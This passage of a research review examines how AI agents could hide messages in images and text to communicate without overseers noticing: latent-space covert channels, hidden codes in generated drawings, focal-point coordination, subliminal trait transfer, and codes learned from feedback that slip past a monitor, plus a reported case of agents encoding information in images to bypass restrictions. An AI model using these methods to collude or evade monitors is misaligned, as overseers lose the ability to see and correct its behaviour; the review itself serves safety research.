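Google introduced SynthID, its watermarking system, for images in August 2023. Gowal and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the system marked all of Google's AI-generated imagery and had by then marked over ten billion images and video frames. A year later, Google put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That figure also covers audio and the products of partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia.

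An encoder adds the mark after the image is generated, so it can mark the output of any generator, and a payload can identify which model or partner an image came from. SynthID-O uses a separate score to detect whether an image is marked. At a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images, it detected 99.98% of marked images after damage of random strength.

To check that people could not see the mark, Google's team compared marked and unmarked copies of the same image side by side. The goal was for team members to pick the marked copy about half the time, as they would by guessing. For the published comparison, outside raters looked at single images and reported visible flaws. SynthID-O's mark added fewer flaws than any competitor's, and StegaStamp's added the most.

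SynthID shows that invisible, machine-readable marks in generated images are practical at scale. Google decides what the marks contain, so SynthID doesn't give AI models a way to communicate with each other. The image generator doesn't write the mark or need to read it, and a language model that requests an image can't influence what the mark contains.

Billions of marked images are in circulation, so hidden data in a picture is no longer suspicious in itself, and a monitor would have to separate authorised marks from everything else. This has become easier for SynthID marks. In October 2026, Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a website where people can check files for marks from Google and its partners. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that failing to find a mark does not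 prove that a person made the file.

### A network that hid data without instructions

The systems described so far hide data because their training rewards it. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a network that hid data although nobody had intended it to. CycleGAN learns to translate pictures from one style to another without matched pairs of examples. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and maps. One network, *F*, learned to turn photos into maps, and another, *G*, learned the reverse.

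The training had two aims. First, the generated maps and photos had to look real to two further networks, which learned to spot fakes. Second, a picture that went through both translations had to come back unchanged. For a photo *x* and a map *y*, the second aim added the following term to the loss, where the double bars measure how much two pictures differ:

‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖ + ‖*F*(*G*(*y*)) − *y*‖

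This is the cyclic consistency loss, which is meant to make the translation keep the content, so that a road in the photo becomes a road on the map.

The reconstructed photos included details that seemed to be missing from the maps. One original photo showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid grey, yet *G* reproduced every dot in its original position. The researchers saw the same effect with nearly every photo. When they increased the contrast of the maps, areas that had looked empty showed a fine pattern that a real map lacked.

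The cyclic consistency loss explains why *F* hid the dots. A map leaves out most of what a photo shows, such as the colours of roofs, so many different photos fit the same map. *G* cannot tell from the visible map which photo is the right one. But the loss penalised every dot missing from the reconstructed photo, while the networks that looked for fakes checked only whether the map looked real. Storing the dots in very faint changes to the map met both requirements, so the training rewarded *F* for doing it.

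To locate the information, the researchers added noise to the maps before *G* received them. Random noise of only 3 steps out of 256 disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did, and JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied more gradually across the picture had little effect. Most of the information about the photo was therefore in the map's faint, fine detail rather than in its visible roads and buildings.

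In another test, they edited a tree into a grass field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, *G* drew both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map didn't reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the rest of the picture.

The hidden code also made *G* easy to manipulate. The researchers could pick any photo and make *G* produce it by adding a faint change to almost any map, calculated the way an attacker would calculate an adversarial pattern. The change needed became smaller during training as *G* grew more sensitive to faint signals, and this sensitivity helped the two networks lower their shared loss.

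This experiment shows that hidden signals can arise without anyone asking for them, but *F* and *G* were trained together, and *F* was adjusted directly to reduce *G*'s errors. Separately trained agents that only exchange pictures have no such connection. The signal also carried only detail from the photo itself, and the experiment gives no evidence that it could carry an unrelated message.

The signal's fragility offers only limited reassurance, because the maps were never damaged during training and *F* was therefore not rewarded for making the signal robust. HiDDeN's results suggest that similar training with compressed images would have favoured a sturdier signal. Chu and colleagues recommend caution with any loss that chains several networks together. They suggest giving the map an extra channel to store the additional information openly.

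### Messages in the latents of a shared autoencoder

Hiding data in generated images may not require a specially trained encoder. In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang (2026) used the autoencoder, an ordinary part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. It compresses a picture into a set of numbers called a latent and can also turn a latent back into a picture. The researchers' program slightly shifted some of the numbers in a picture's latent, with the direction of each shift standing for a bit, and then decoded the latent into a normal-looking picture. A receiving program compressed that picture again and read the bits from the new latent.

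The message has to survive this round trip, which does not reproduce the latent exactly. At the tested strength, the receiver recovered more than 97% of the bits for three collections of pictures and three autoencoders. With stronger shifts, the message also survived JPEG compression, shrinking, screenshots and added noise. *Round-Trip Latent Geometry in Diffusion VAEs Enables Covert Channels* reports that some positions in the latent preserve a shift much better than others, and that the picture's content also affects how well a shift is preserved. Whether a monitor notices the message depends mainly on what it can compare the picture with.

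The sender and receiver don't need the same copy of the autoencoder. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* reports that 99% to 100% of the bits came through when the two used different but compatible checkpoints (saved versions of the trained network). Adversarial patterns often transfer much less reliably between models. The difference is probably because compatible autoencoders represent pictures in nearly the same way, so a shift in one means the same in the other. Such a code could therefore work across a family of image generators.

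Watermark designers have used the same property. *Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping* (2026) describes a method that writes an identifier of 32 or 128 bits into the latent, also without training a network. The 128-bit version uses 1,024 of the latent's 16,384 numbers. When the researchers moved the method to another version of Stable Diffusion, it still decoded between 89.8% and 99.6% of the marks, depending on the damage to the images. The method is technically very close to the covert channel, but it counts as a watermark because its purpose is to let the overseer trace who made an image.

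Ge-Wang and colleagues describe the sender and receiver as AI agents, but the researchers' own code placed the bits, and no agent chose to hide anything. The researchers had also given both sides compatible autoencoders and a shared seed, which acts as the key, in advance. The experiment therefore tests whether the channel works, because the researchers had already settled the questions in premises 3 and 4.

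An agent would also need the right tools to use the channel. The sender must be able to change the latent, so a written request to an image generator is not enough. The receiver must run the image through a compatible autoencoder, because vision-language models normally use a different kind of encoder. An agent that can install and run software could meet both requirements. It could also run StegaStamp or SteganoGAN, whose developers have published their code. The software would hide the data, so the agent would only need to know that it exists and decide to use it.

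## Whether a model can write and read hidden messages unaided

A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT has no network trained to hide data in images. To meet premise 2 on its own, it has to devise a hiding method and carry it out using its normal way of making pictures, which is often writing SVG code.

### Fifty messages in fifty drawings

Kezin and colleagues tested whether Claude Fable 5.1, at its maximum reasoning effort, could write and read hidden messages unaided. For each of 50 short messages, they asked the model for a drawing that hid the message, without telling it how. A second copy of Fable, in a new session, received a screenshot of the drawing but not its SVG code, and had to say whether it contained a message and what the message was. The two copies had not agreed on a method.

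Fable recovered 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars*. Fable had therefore encoded at least 44 messages legibly, so at least five of its 11 failures as a reader involved legible messages. A gap of five drawings is too small to establish that Astra is the better reader in general.

Each letter had its own visual element in all of the drawings, which Kezin and colleagues sorted into five families. In by far the largest family, with 33 drawings, Fable drew a row of similar objects, and the height of each object stood for a letter. In 23 of these drawings the objects were buildings in a night skyline, with a moon and stars that carried no information. In another drawing the stars carried the message, "The monster acts on the moonshine module", above a lake and mountains.

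The other 17 drawings used different features, such as the tilt of objects or their fill colours. The researchers published one example from each family, and the Fable reader decoded all of them except a drawing that stored the letters' standard computer codes as colours. One failure proves little, but this drawing may have been harder because slightly different colours don't suggest an obvious decoding method, whereas a row of uneven towers resembles a bar chart and so suggests measuring the bars.

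As a writer, Astra instead favoured Morse code and acrostics, in which the first letters of words or lines spell out the message. As Dellinger points out, these codes are not new, and a person who knows Morse code could read some of the messages too. More notably, the models chose a code without help and, as readers, worked out a code that nobody had explained to them. Fable's strong preference for heights also bears on premise 3, because a receiver that would have chosen the same code has a good idea where to look.

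### How much the instructions helped

The researchers told Fable to hide a message, so the experiment tests whether it can but doesn't estimate how often it would during ordinary work. They also told the readers to look for a message and let them use Python.

An agent that receives pictures during a normal task gets no such hint. Dellinger mentions a user on X who had to give Fable and Astra quite leading prompts before they found the message in the starry sky. This is an anecdote about one picture, but it fits how these models work, since a request to describe a night landscape gives them no reason to measure the stars. Models therefore probably find such messages unprompted much less often than 39 or 44 times in 50.

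However, agents with information to pass on may not need a researcher to tell them to hide it in an image. Dellinger connects the study to the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in which OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions on their actions.

Python also lets the reader write a short program that finds the top of each building and converts the heights to numbers. The scores of 39 and 44 are therefore for a model using software, and the same model might do worse by eye alone. The writer needs such help less, because SVG is text and the model can type the height it has chosen. Writing is therefore easier than reading when the code is in the visible content, but this does not hold for wordless adversarial patterns.

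### What fits in a night sky

The message in the stars has 40 characters, with one star for each letter and each space. Twenty-six letters and a space make 27 symbols, and a choice among 27 symbols carries log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits:

40 × 4.75 = 190 bits

Overwriting the last digits of a 512 by 512 image gives 786,432 bits, about 4,100 times as many. The sentence contains less than 190 bits of information because English is predictable. For example, few letters other than "e" can follow "moonshin".

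Still, 190 bits falls between the capacities of two trained watermarking networks that withstand damage, StegaStamp (100 bits) and PixelSeal (256 bits). JPEG compression doesn't move the stars, and moderate shrinking should do little harm as long as the heights for different letters remain distinguishable. Redrawing the picture, however, could move everything. The readers in the experiment worked from screenshots, so the messages they recovered had already survived one conversion.

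However, the sender must make the picture to suit the message. PixelSeal can mark any photograph, whereas Fable's usual method needs a scene with a row of similar objects, one for each character. A page of text would take about two thousand stars or many skylines, and an agent that suddenly sends dozens of skylines is conspicuous.

Longer messages also give the reader more chances to make a mistake. If a reader measures each star correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 40 characters right in only about 67% of attempts (0.99^40 ≈ 0.67). A language model can compensate by guessing a misread letter from the rest of the word.

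### Readers that guess

Guessing helps a model read hidden messages in ordinary English but causes errors in other messages. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in text in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They edited texts whose hidden messages a reading model had recovered correctly, then had Gemini 3.5 Flash read them again under the same instructions. Some edits left the hidden message unchanged, some replaced it entirely, and some changed a single character. A program confirmed what each edited text encoded.

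| Change to the hidden message | Texts | Model gave the old message | Model gave the new message | Model gave something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 59 | – | 1 |
| Whole message replaced | 49 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| One character changed | 58 | 44 | 4 | 10 |

Gemini read completely new messages almost every time, so it was clearly using the text. But when a one-letter change turned "me" into "ne", it still answered "me". Most likely the model recovers enough letters to recognise a familiar word and fills in the rest.

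This automatically corrects errors in a hidden message as long as the message consists of common words. A password or an account number has no likely spelling, so the same tendency could change it without any sign of an error. It also complicates the usual way of scoring such experiments. Tailor and colleagues note that comparing Gemini's answers only with the original messages would have counted those 44 wrong readings as successes.

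A reader might also report a message in a picture that contains none. This risk is greater with building heights than with the tiny print that Vohra and Xu tested, which models rarely claimed to have read when they couldn't. Any row of buildings yields a sequence of numbers, and a model told to find letters in it can try one scale after another until a word seems to appear. The scores of 39 and 44 don't measure how often this happens, because all 50 drawings contained a message.

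Even a low rate of false readings would spoil a channel in which messages are rare. Suppose an agent examines 1,000 pictures, ten of which carry a message. It reads nine of the ten, but it also "finds" a message in 2% of the other 990:

990 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false messages

In that case, about two thirds of the messages the agent reports are invented. If it acts on them, it fails to coordinate with the sender and may do something odd enough for an overseer to notice. The sender could mark genuine messages with an agreed sign, but two agents that have never been in contact have not agreed on one.

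### Evidence from hidden messages in text

Tailor and colleagues ran a larger study of messages hidden in text, which helps separate the skill of writing a hidden message from the skill of reading one. They had three smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, write 7,200 answers to everyday requests, each meant to hide a short private message using one of six encoding rules. The model that had written an answer then tried to recover the message from it, knowing the rule, while a program independently checked whether the message could be rebuilt from the text.

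The program could rebuild a message that the model had missed in 168 texts. Some models that wrote the texts failed in more basic ways. Under one rule, 337 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 answers were too short to hold the message.

The program also found 706 texts in which patterns of word lengths or first letters spelled out the message, although the rules did not call for these patterns. Gemini wrote 675 of them, 28% of all its texts, compared with 23 by Claude and eight by GPT. Coincidence is unlikely, because the same search found nothing in 1,500 texts that the researchers had paired with unrelated messages. Tailor and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because they developed some of the search procedures after inspecting the texts. A program may also recover a message that the model did not place deliberately. Still, it looks as if Gemini, like Fable with its skylines, made up its own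 code where its instructions left a gap.

GPT and Claude could rarely read that code. On 158 texts with one of these patterns, nearly all written by Gemini, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT recovered 19 and Claude recovered one. With the drawings, however, a rival company's model read more of Fable's messages than Fable did.

In a further test on 72 of Gemini's texts, Claude recovered 5 messages and GPT recovered 16. When the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols, the scores rose to 57 for Claude and 30 for GPT. When they gave GPT the correct symbols, it rebuilt all 72 messages. This indicates that GPT understood the codes but failed at the tedious step of picking the right symbols out of the text. A few lines of Python can do this step without errors, which may partly explain why the readers of the drawings did so well.

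Larger models can hide short messages in text without arousing much suspicion. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, gave eight frontier models a hiding rule, two worked examples and a list of values to conceal in the answer to an ordinary question. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked from 1 to 10. With several combinations of model and rule, the answers encoded the values accurately and received low suspicion ratings.

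The models did far worse when they had to work out the values as they wrote, using the hidden symbols as notes for a calculation in several steps. Almost no combination was both accurate and inconspicuous. The first few values were right, but the rest were no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues suspect that the models worked out the first steps internally and then wrote down the results, which is easier than using the hidden symbols to calculate.

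Training widened the difference. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, learned to pass on hidden messages almost perfectly within about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded accurate and inconspicuous answers. Hidden calculation reached only 69% accuracy after 760 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

Secret communication between agents doesn't require the harder skill of reasoning in secret, because the sender can decide what to say in its usual way and then hide the finished message. Evidence that models reason poorly in secret is therefore little reassurance that they also communicate poorly in secret.

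In one exception in the study, GPT-5.5 managed the hidden calculation when the visible task was a packing puzzle. It got 92% of the final answers right, compared with 46% when it had to answer without any working. The visible solution to such a puzzle consists of many trial packings, and it hardly matters which ones the model tries, so it can choose them to suit the hidden notes. A picture of an imaginary skyline allows the same freedom, because no building in it has a correct height and a viewer has nothing to compare it with. It is therefore probably easier to hide a message in an invented scene than in a chart or diagram, where a wrong value could attract attention.

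### What a model does itself and what software does for it

A model with no programs to help it can still do more with a picture file than its normal vision allows. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, saved a picture of a playing card, 100 by 150 pixels, as a plain text file of 45,000 colour values. The file gave no width or height. They asked Astra what the file contained and forbade all tools except those needed to read it. Astra recognised the numbers as image data and, when asked what the image might be, correctly answered that it was a playing card, probably the jack of spades. It named the same card when they repeated the test with a version 94 pixels wide, so it had not simply assumed a round number for the width.

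A text file gives a model an image's exact pixel values, including their last digits, which it does not get from the patches its vision receives. The model might therefore be able to read messages hidden in fine detail, but this would be difficult. A model can recognise a card from the general arrangement of light and dark, and the jack of spades is a familiar picture. To read a message in the last digits, it would have to extract thousands of digits in order with very few mistakes, and the list for a 512 by 512 image is 17 times as long as the card's. Eam and Skye raise a broader concern based on their results, that Astra can do a fair amount of computation that leaves no trace for a monitor to read.

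An agent that can run code doesn't need to be able to write or read hidden messages unaided. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that coding agents could build strong systems for hiding messages in text, using either a research paper on their computer or what they found on the web. When a component was missing, agents added it or built a related system instead. They could also insert the hiding program into the existing software of a group of agents. Until recently, one could hope that the difficult mathematics behind these systems would stop agents from building them.

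Some of the test's assumptions favoured the agents. The sender and receiver already shared a secret key, and the monitor saw everything the agents sent but not how they used their tools. An overseer who recorded tool use might well notice an agent writing a message encoder. The researchers also acknowledge that ordinary agents rarely have everything they need to hide messages, so they removed some of these resources in part of the tests. They did not test images, but an agent would have less to build there because complete programs for hiding data in images are already public.

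The two abilities call for different precautions. If a company stops an agent from running code, the agent can no longer use high-capacity methods such as SteganoGAN. When receiving messages, it also loses the measuring tools that helped with Fable's drawings. But it can still write an SVG file with a sentence hidden in the skyline, because that only requires writing text. Logging tool use would not expose the sentence either, because the log would contain only the drawing.

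*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* expresses the overall danger as a product of three probabilities:

P(harmful hidden message) = P(agents can build the system) × P(they choose compatible systems) × P(the leaked information does harm)

The formula simplifies by treating its three terms as independent, although agents that are good at building such systems may also be good at guessing what another agent would build. Still, it shows how much the result now depends on the middle term. If agents succeed at building a system 90% of the time and choose compatible ones 5% of the time, the product can't exceed 4.5%. Even if they always succeeded at building one, the limit would rise only to 5%.

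## How two models could come to share a code

Premise 3 is that two models can settle on the same code without arranging it. This is hard to test with most of the channels described so far, because people arranged the code beforehand by training the two sides together or giving them a key.

Without such help, two models could still end up with the same code. Both might pick the most obvious one. They might share so many parameters that data from one affects the other in ways it doesn't affect models that don't share them. Or they might start with no code and develop one by learning which of their exchanges succeed.

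### The code that comes to mind first

People can often coordinate without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Such an answer, called a focal point, may be no better than other answers, but each person expects the other to think of it.

*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* treats the choice of a hiding method as the same kind of problem. The researchers asked Anthropic models of different sizes to plan a scheme for hiding messages in text that a partner, planning separately, would also choose. If models choose scheme *a* with probability P(*a*), two independent choices match with probability

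Σ P(*a*)²

The paper calls this the Schelling sharpness of the situation. To estimate it from *n* plans, of which *m* choose a given scheme, the researchers calculated the share of all pairs of plans that match:

coordination index = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) ÷ *n*(*n* − 1)

If 60 of 100 plans use one scheme, 30 use another and 10 use a third, the index is (60 × 59 + 30 × 29 + 10 × 9) ÷ (100 × 99), or about 45%.

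The agents must choose the same scheme and also match on every setting that affects decoding, such as the block size or the vocabulary. The researchers therefore calculated separate indices for the scheme, the individual settings, and complete coordination. The last index multiplies the matching rates for the scheme and each of its settings, and counts only plans that would work. If the scheme in the example has five settings and agents match on each 70% of the time, complete coordination falls to 45% × 0.7⁵, or less than 8%.

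Each model wrote 100 plans in each of eight situations, which varied in whether the scheme had to be undetectable, whether the agents had a shared secret key or a system of public keys, and whether the prompt stressed that both agents knew the same facts. More capable models generally agreed more often on the scheme and on individual settings, but the rate of complete coordination stayed near zero in most situations. It was exactly zero whenever the scheme had to be undetectable, usually because there was at least one setting on which the agents never matched. The paper concludes from these results that the main barrier is now agreement, not skill.

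The estimate of complete coordination may be too low. Multiplying the rates assumes that the choices are independent, but they often go together. If two settings each have two equally popular values, the calculation gives a 25% chance of matching on both. But if everyone who picks the first value of one setting also picks the first value of the other, the true chance is 50%. The models also had no tools in this part of the study, whereas two agents that can search the web might find the same published program and use its default settings.

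A code in the visible content of a picture has fewer settings to match. Claude Fable 5.1 often draws skylines in which the height of each building stands for a letter, and this habit looks like a focal point. Of the 50 drawings collected by Kezin and colleagues, 33 use heights, so the chance that two picked at random both do is about 43% (33/50 × 32/49). The model reading the picture also sees it before having to settle on a code.

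Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured focal points more directly in *Despite Instructions*. They asked separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to match four values with four sentences about the weather, either as a sender or as a receiver. Senders and receivers agreed completely, ranking the sentences from clear skies to a thunderstorm. With 64 sentences that combined weather, time of day and altitude, they still agreed 91% of the time, compared with less than 2% expected from guessing. A choice among 64 sentences carries 6 bits, so two copies of the model could usually communicate 6 bits per message without prior contact.

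The researchers openly told these models to coordinate and showed both sides the full list of sentences. Their agreement also depended on the situation. Sol's senders and receivers agreed completely on four compass directions when asked separately, but a receiver in an actual game initially guessed only 59% correctly. With four near-identical sentences about an inspection, its initial accuracy was 25%, the same as chance.

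Focal points are a poor basis for secrecy, because a monitor can guess the same code that the agents do. An overseer can ask another copy of Fable how it would hide a message, then check the places it suggests first, such as the heights of the buildings. A secret key would solve this problem for the agents, but two agents that have never been in contact don't share one.

### What copies of the same model have in common

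A model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during its training, could take the place of a key. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a "student", an ordinary copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards.

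The researchers call this subliminal learning, and it can transmit harmful traits as well as a love of owls. One teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1, had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained a student on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers.

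Traits passed reliably only between models that had started from the same parameters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, influenced each other. Other pairs of different models showed no reliable effect.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. In a simple case, teacher and student start with identical parameters, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. The student then learns to imitate the teacher's output on some unrelated input. Let the matrix *A* describe how the output for that input responds to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about *A*Δ. If the training reduces the squared difference, a small step of size η changes the student's parameters by

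η*A*ᵀ*A*Δ

To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, take its inner product with Δ:

Δ · η*A*ᵀ*A*Δ = η‖*A*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its *A* is different and most of the difference between its output and the teacher's has nothing to do with the trait.

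The theorem gives the direction of one small training step but not the strength of the effect after thousands of steps. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was fragile in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. A number called the rank sets the add-on's size. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both grew weaker at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters.

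The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation. At one rank, a student of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty one. The untrained model named them in 9%.

The paper's title is probably too strong. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, which don't need LoRA, and their strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. But the paper's findings suggest that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass anything on in open models.

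The common starting point resembles a shared key because a list of numbers that changes the behaviour of a model with that starting point doesn't have the same effect on a model without it. But the developer can discover the effect by training another copy of the first model on the numbers and seeing what changes.

Subliminal learning also gives two deployed agents no means of discussing a plan. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training it on them, its preference for the animal did not increase. Agents at work normally have fixed parameters, so a picture or a list of numbers from one would not change the other in this way. Even in training, the student picks up only a general tendency, which the teacher doesn't select as a message and the student can't answer. The effect matters for companies that train models on other models' output.

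### Learning a code from success and failure

Two agents that work together repeatedly don't need to agree on a code at the start. Dineen and colleagues tested whether such agents could develop one while their parameters stayed fixed, without a key, examples or a chance to negotiate.

In the first experiment, a sender saw one of four secret values and was instructed to keep it confidential. It also saw a public inspection report and four one-sentence summaries of it, and chose one summary for the receiver. The receiver then guessed the secret value. Both learned only whether the guess was right, and both kept a record of their own side of earlier rounds. Each pair of models played 15 games of 24 rounds.

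The researchers measured the agents' agreement with a quantity they call compatibility. Let *q*ˢ(*m* | *s*) be the probability that the sender chooses message *m* for secret *s*, and *q*ᴿ(*s* | *m*) the probability that the receiver guesses *s* on getting *m*. With *K* equally likely secrets,

*J* = (1 ÷ *K*) × Σ over *s* and *m* of *q*ˢ(*m* | *s*) × *q*ᴿ(*s* | *m*)

*J* is the chance that the receiver's next guess will be right, given what both agents have experienced so far.

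With four secrets and four sentences, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes that give each secret its own sentence. If both agents pick one of these at random, they pick the same code once in 24 times, or about 4%. *J* is nevertheless 25% on average, because two different codes can still agree on some of the secrets. Compared with any given code, 9 of the 24 match on no secret, 8 match on one, 6 match on two, and one matches on all four:

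(9 × 0 + 8 × 1 + 6 × 2 + 1 × 4) ÷ 24 = 1 secret in 4

So 25% is the score for two agents with no understanding between them.

After 24 rounds, pairs of Sol agents reached 95% accuracy. The study reports results for nine pairs of models, six of which scored above chance. The receiver's ability seems to matter a great deal. Sol learned to read messages from Claude Sonnet 5, but when the two swapped roles, Sonnet made the same guess on every final check and scored 25%.

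Much of the learning depended on feedback. The researchers took 20 games between Sol agents after eight rounds, when accuracy was 54%, and continued each one both with and without further feedback. Accuracy rose to 88% with feedback but stayed at about 58% without it, even though the agents kept exchanging messages.

This kind of learning doesn't require a sophisticated strategy. Dineen and colleagues considered a receiver that only keeps a list of possible meanings for each sentence and crosses off those that fail. They calculated that if the sender never changed its code, this receiver would be right 71% of the time after eight rounds and almost 99% after 24. Sol had a somewhat harder task, because the sender was also learning and could change its code.

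Feedback can also correct a misleading focal point. In the weather game, the researchers made the sender use a code that contradicted the natural order from clear skies to thunderstorms. The receiver got every guess wrong at first but had learned the new code by the eighth round. With 64 sentences, accuracy rose only from 0% to 3% over 24 rounds. To share a large code, models therefore need either a good focal point or many rounds of feedback.

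### A secret in ordinary sentences

In the main experiment, the sender wrote its own messages. It worked for a security company and knew which of four network connections was malicious, but had to keep this confidential. In each of 60 rounds, it wrote an update of 12 to 20 words based on a public report that never changed. The receiver, which worked for a customer, chose one connection to block, and the team scored if it chose the malicious one. A separate Sol agent read every update and had to stop any that seemed to reveal the malicious connection, including through a code.

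Five models each played ten games as the sender, always with Sol as the receiver. The table shows the final results. When the receiver had its history, any message the monitor blocked counted as a failure. In the test without history, the receiver saw a placeholder instead of the blocked message and still guessed, so it could be right by luck.

| Sender | Correct, receiver has its history | Correct, receiver has no history | Messages the monitor let through |
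|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 26.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 20.6% | 94.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 30.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 30.6% | 10.0% |

In one Sol game, the updates for different findings differed only slightly in how they described the investigating team. When the researchers replaced Sol's final updates with ones written for other findings, the receiver followed the replacement in all 160 cases. Without its history of earlier rounds, the receiver's accuracy was close to chance. The history therefore let it decode the updates without being given a key, and the latest eight rounds were enough for 96% accuracy.

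The monitor, which read each update separately, had no such history. An overseer with the receiver's records might have done better. In the game with ready-made sentences, a simple program used these records to look up which guess had most often succeeded for each sentence. It was right 61% of the time on messages from Sonnet, compared with 65% for the Sol receiver.

Free text should be harder to learn from than four fixed sentences. A receiver that treated every new wording as a separate message would stay near 25%, because it would rarely see the same wording twice. So Sol's success means the sender kept using similar wording, the receiver generalised from one wording to the next, or both.

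Some updates gave the receiver extra help, for example by claiming that somebody was already reviewing the logs, a detail that wasn't in the report. A few spelled out the answer with the first letters of their words. Dineen and colleagues excluded all such updates from Sol and Terra. On the remaining 228, the receiver was right 220 times with its history and 63 times without it, so the extra help doesn't explain the result.

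Of the other models, Luna wrote updates that usually passed the monitor but conveyed nothing to the receiver, while the monitor blocked nearly all of Sonnet's. Opus succeeded in three of its ten games. In one of them, it used the first letters of adjectives as a code, which was obvious enough that the receiver got 13 of 16 findings right even without its history.

Sol did worse in an earlier study by the same researchers, in which the sender also had to keep a secret. Only two of 20 games between Sol agents met the standard for a working channel. In the main experiment, the sender saw which connection the receiver had blocked and whether that choice was right, so it could tell how the receiver had understood each message. Many real agents would see as much of their partners' actions. The experiment therefore shows that capable models can develop a code this way, but not that they usually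 will.

### Codes about pictures, and codes in pictures

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of images. The sender and receiver saw the same ten pictures in different orders. The sender described one picture in a few words, and the receiver had to identify it. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. In some games, the researchers told the sender to invent a language that the receiver would understand but an outsider would not.

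These games had three versions. In the first, the receiver had the sender's dictionary. In the second, the receiver was given the aim but had to invent its own language from the same pictures to interpret the message. In the third, a model acting as the overseer read the message as if it were ordinary language. The table gives the share of correct answers for pictures of flags, with 300 rounds each.

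| Sender | Reader | With the dictionary | With its own invented language | As an unsuspecting overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL | 72% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen2-VL | GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 46% |

Without a shared dictionary, two copies of the same model did much better than a mixed pair. The copies probably tended to choose similar words and rules, as with Sol and the weather sentences. The dictionary helped mixed pairs more because they had less in common.

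Outsiders found these languages hard, but not impossible, to follow. GPT-4o, acting as an overseer, still picked the right flag more than half the time. Fifteen human volunteers chose correctly 31% of the time when GPT-4o used its secret language and 85% of the time when it described the flags normally.

The paper concludes that models can independently develop languages that outsiders can't understand, which overstates how well the languages would resist a suspicious monitor. The receiver that invented its own language had only the pictures, the message and the knowledge that the sender was using a code, all of which a monitor could have too. A monitor running GPT-4o that expected a code should therefore get about 71% of the flags right, the same as the intended receiver. To stop such a monitor from reading the messages, the agents would need information it lacks, such as the dictionary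 or a private history of successes and failures.

The messages in this experiment were words about pictures, not pictures with something hidden in them. Dineen and colleagues also used only text, and no similar feedback experiment with generated images is known. With images, the basic requirements would be the same. The sender would have to be able to vary the picture consistently, and the receiver would have to remember earlier pictures and learn which of its guesses were right.

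A model that draws by writing SVG code could easily meet the first requirement. With an image generator, each picture also varies in many ways that the sender didn't choose. The receiver would have to use one yes-or-no answer per round to work out which differences matter, and this would probably take longer than it does with a 20-word update.

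## When hidden communication becomes collusion

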